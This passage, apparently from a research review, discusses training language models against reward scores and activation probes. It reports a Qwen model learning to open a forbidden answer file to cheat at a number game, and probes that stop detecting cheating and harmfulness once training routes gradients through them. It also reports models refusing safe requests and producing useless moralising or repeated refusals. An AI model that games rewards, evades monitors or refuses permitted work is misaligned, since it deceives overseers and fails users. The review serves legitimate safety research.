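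They then looked for other ways the model could have reduced its errors. The model had remained about as informative, with 63.4 factual claims on average in its uninterrupted answers, compared with 63.6 before training. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so there was no clear change in general quality.

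Training did have one side effect. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim 29 to 43% of the time, but the trained model never did. This is probably because the reward rules give credit for successful corrections and retractions but not for keeping a true claim. The 58% figure already subtracts the errors this introduced, a little under one per answer.

The evaluation also has a weakness, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and measured the final results. An error that Gemini makes consistently would go unnoticed unless the researchers caught it when they audited some of its labels by hand. A similar project on preference would face a bigger problem, because Gemini could check a drug's approval date by searching, but no search can establish which of two replies a person would prefer.

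### Updating the score during training

If training moves replies away from those the score was fitted to, researchers can keep updating the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called R2M. Its reward model takes as input both the reply and the last-layer activations of the language model being trained. After each training step, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as a preference pair, and uses these pairs to update the reward head and the component that processes the activations.

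AlpacaEval 2 uses an automated judge to compare replies and adjusts for their length. When Llama-3-8B was trained with the reinforcement learning method RLOO, its adjusted win rate was 28.4% with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with R2M. Its replies were also shorter with R2M, averaging 2,011 characters instead of 2,186. Replacing the activations with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information. On a held-out part of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

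These are good results, but the method adds no new information about what people want, because the labels for each update come from the reward model's own scores. If the score is 0.8q + 0.6l, the highest-scoring reply will on average exceed the lowest-scoring one in quality and length in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the difference of means over such pairs recovers the same biased direction. The shorter replies suggest that R2M did not make a length bias worse in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether it can correct a bias. That would require human judgements of replies written late in training.

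*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to decide which replies to train on. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the method takes the difference in activations between the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring one, then transforms it with a small network. Most of the transformed differences point roughly the same way, but a few high-scoring replies produce differences that disagree strongly with the rest. The method replaces those replies with others to the same prompt, which the researchers report makes training more stable and improves the final model. But agreement within a batch has the same limitation as agreement between directions. If most replies in a batch scored highly because they were long, the method could replace an excellent short reply because it disagrees with them.

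### What training does to the probe

Training against a score can also change the activations that the score depends on. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used internal directions to discourage unwanted behaviour and then checked whether the original probes still worked. Their language-model experiments concerned sycophancy, cheating and harmful answers, not human preference.

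In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B played a number game whose answer was in a file it was told not to open. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96 to 98% of the games honestly.

In another study, Fel and colleagues used the score as the entire task reward. They rewarded Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B for answers that scored low on a harmfulness direction read from a frozen copy of the original model. A standard measure of harmfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models. The models also refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2 to 10% under an earlier method that trained directly on the activations.

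How well the original probe worked after training depended mainly on how training used the score. Using the score only as a reward makes low-scoring text more likely, but if training also passes gradients through the score, it can lower the score by changing the activations for the same text. The table shows how well the probes worked afterwards, measured by balanced accuracy for cheating and AUC for harmfulness. Chance is 0.5 for both.

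| Target | Original probe, before training | Original probe, score used only as a reward | Original probe, gradients through the score | Refitted probe, gradients through the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

When models were trained with gradients through the score, the original probes lost much of their accuracy, but new linear probes on the same layer worked about as well as the originals had before. The models still represented cheating and harmfulness, in a form that the original probes could not detect. In a longer run on Mistral, the original harmfulness probe's AUC fell to 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, while refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. For sycophancy, the researchers trained a model on preference pairs while penalising its reliance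 on a direction. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe remained perfect.

The figures for cheating and harmfulness come from running the trained models over a fixed set of texts they had not written. They measure whether the activations changed, not whether the probe still works on the text the trained model now produces. Fel and colleagues found that one can be true without the other. When they extended training with the frozen copy, the answers degenerated into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. These answers may have been harmless, as the scores indicated, but they were useless.

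A frozen copy would protect a preference direction in the same limited way, by keeping the measure fixed while the replies change. Refitting the direction is also harder for preference than for cheating, because only people can say which of the new replies they prefer, whereas a program can check whether a model opened a file.
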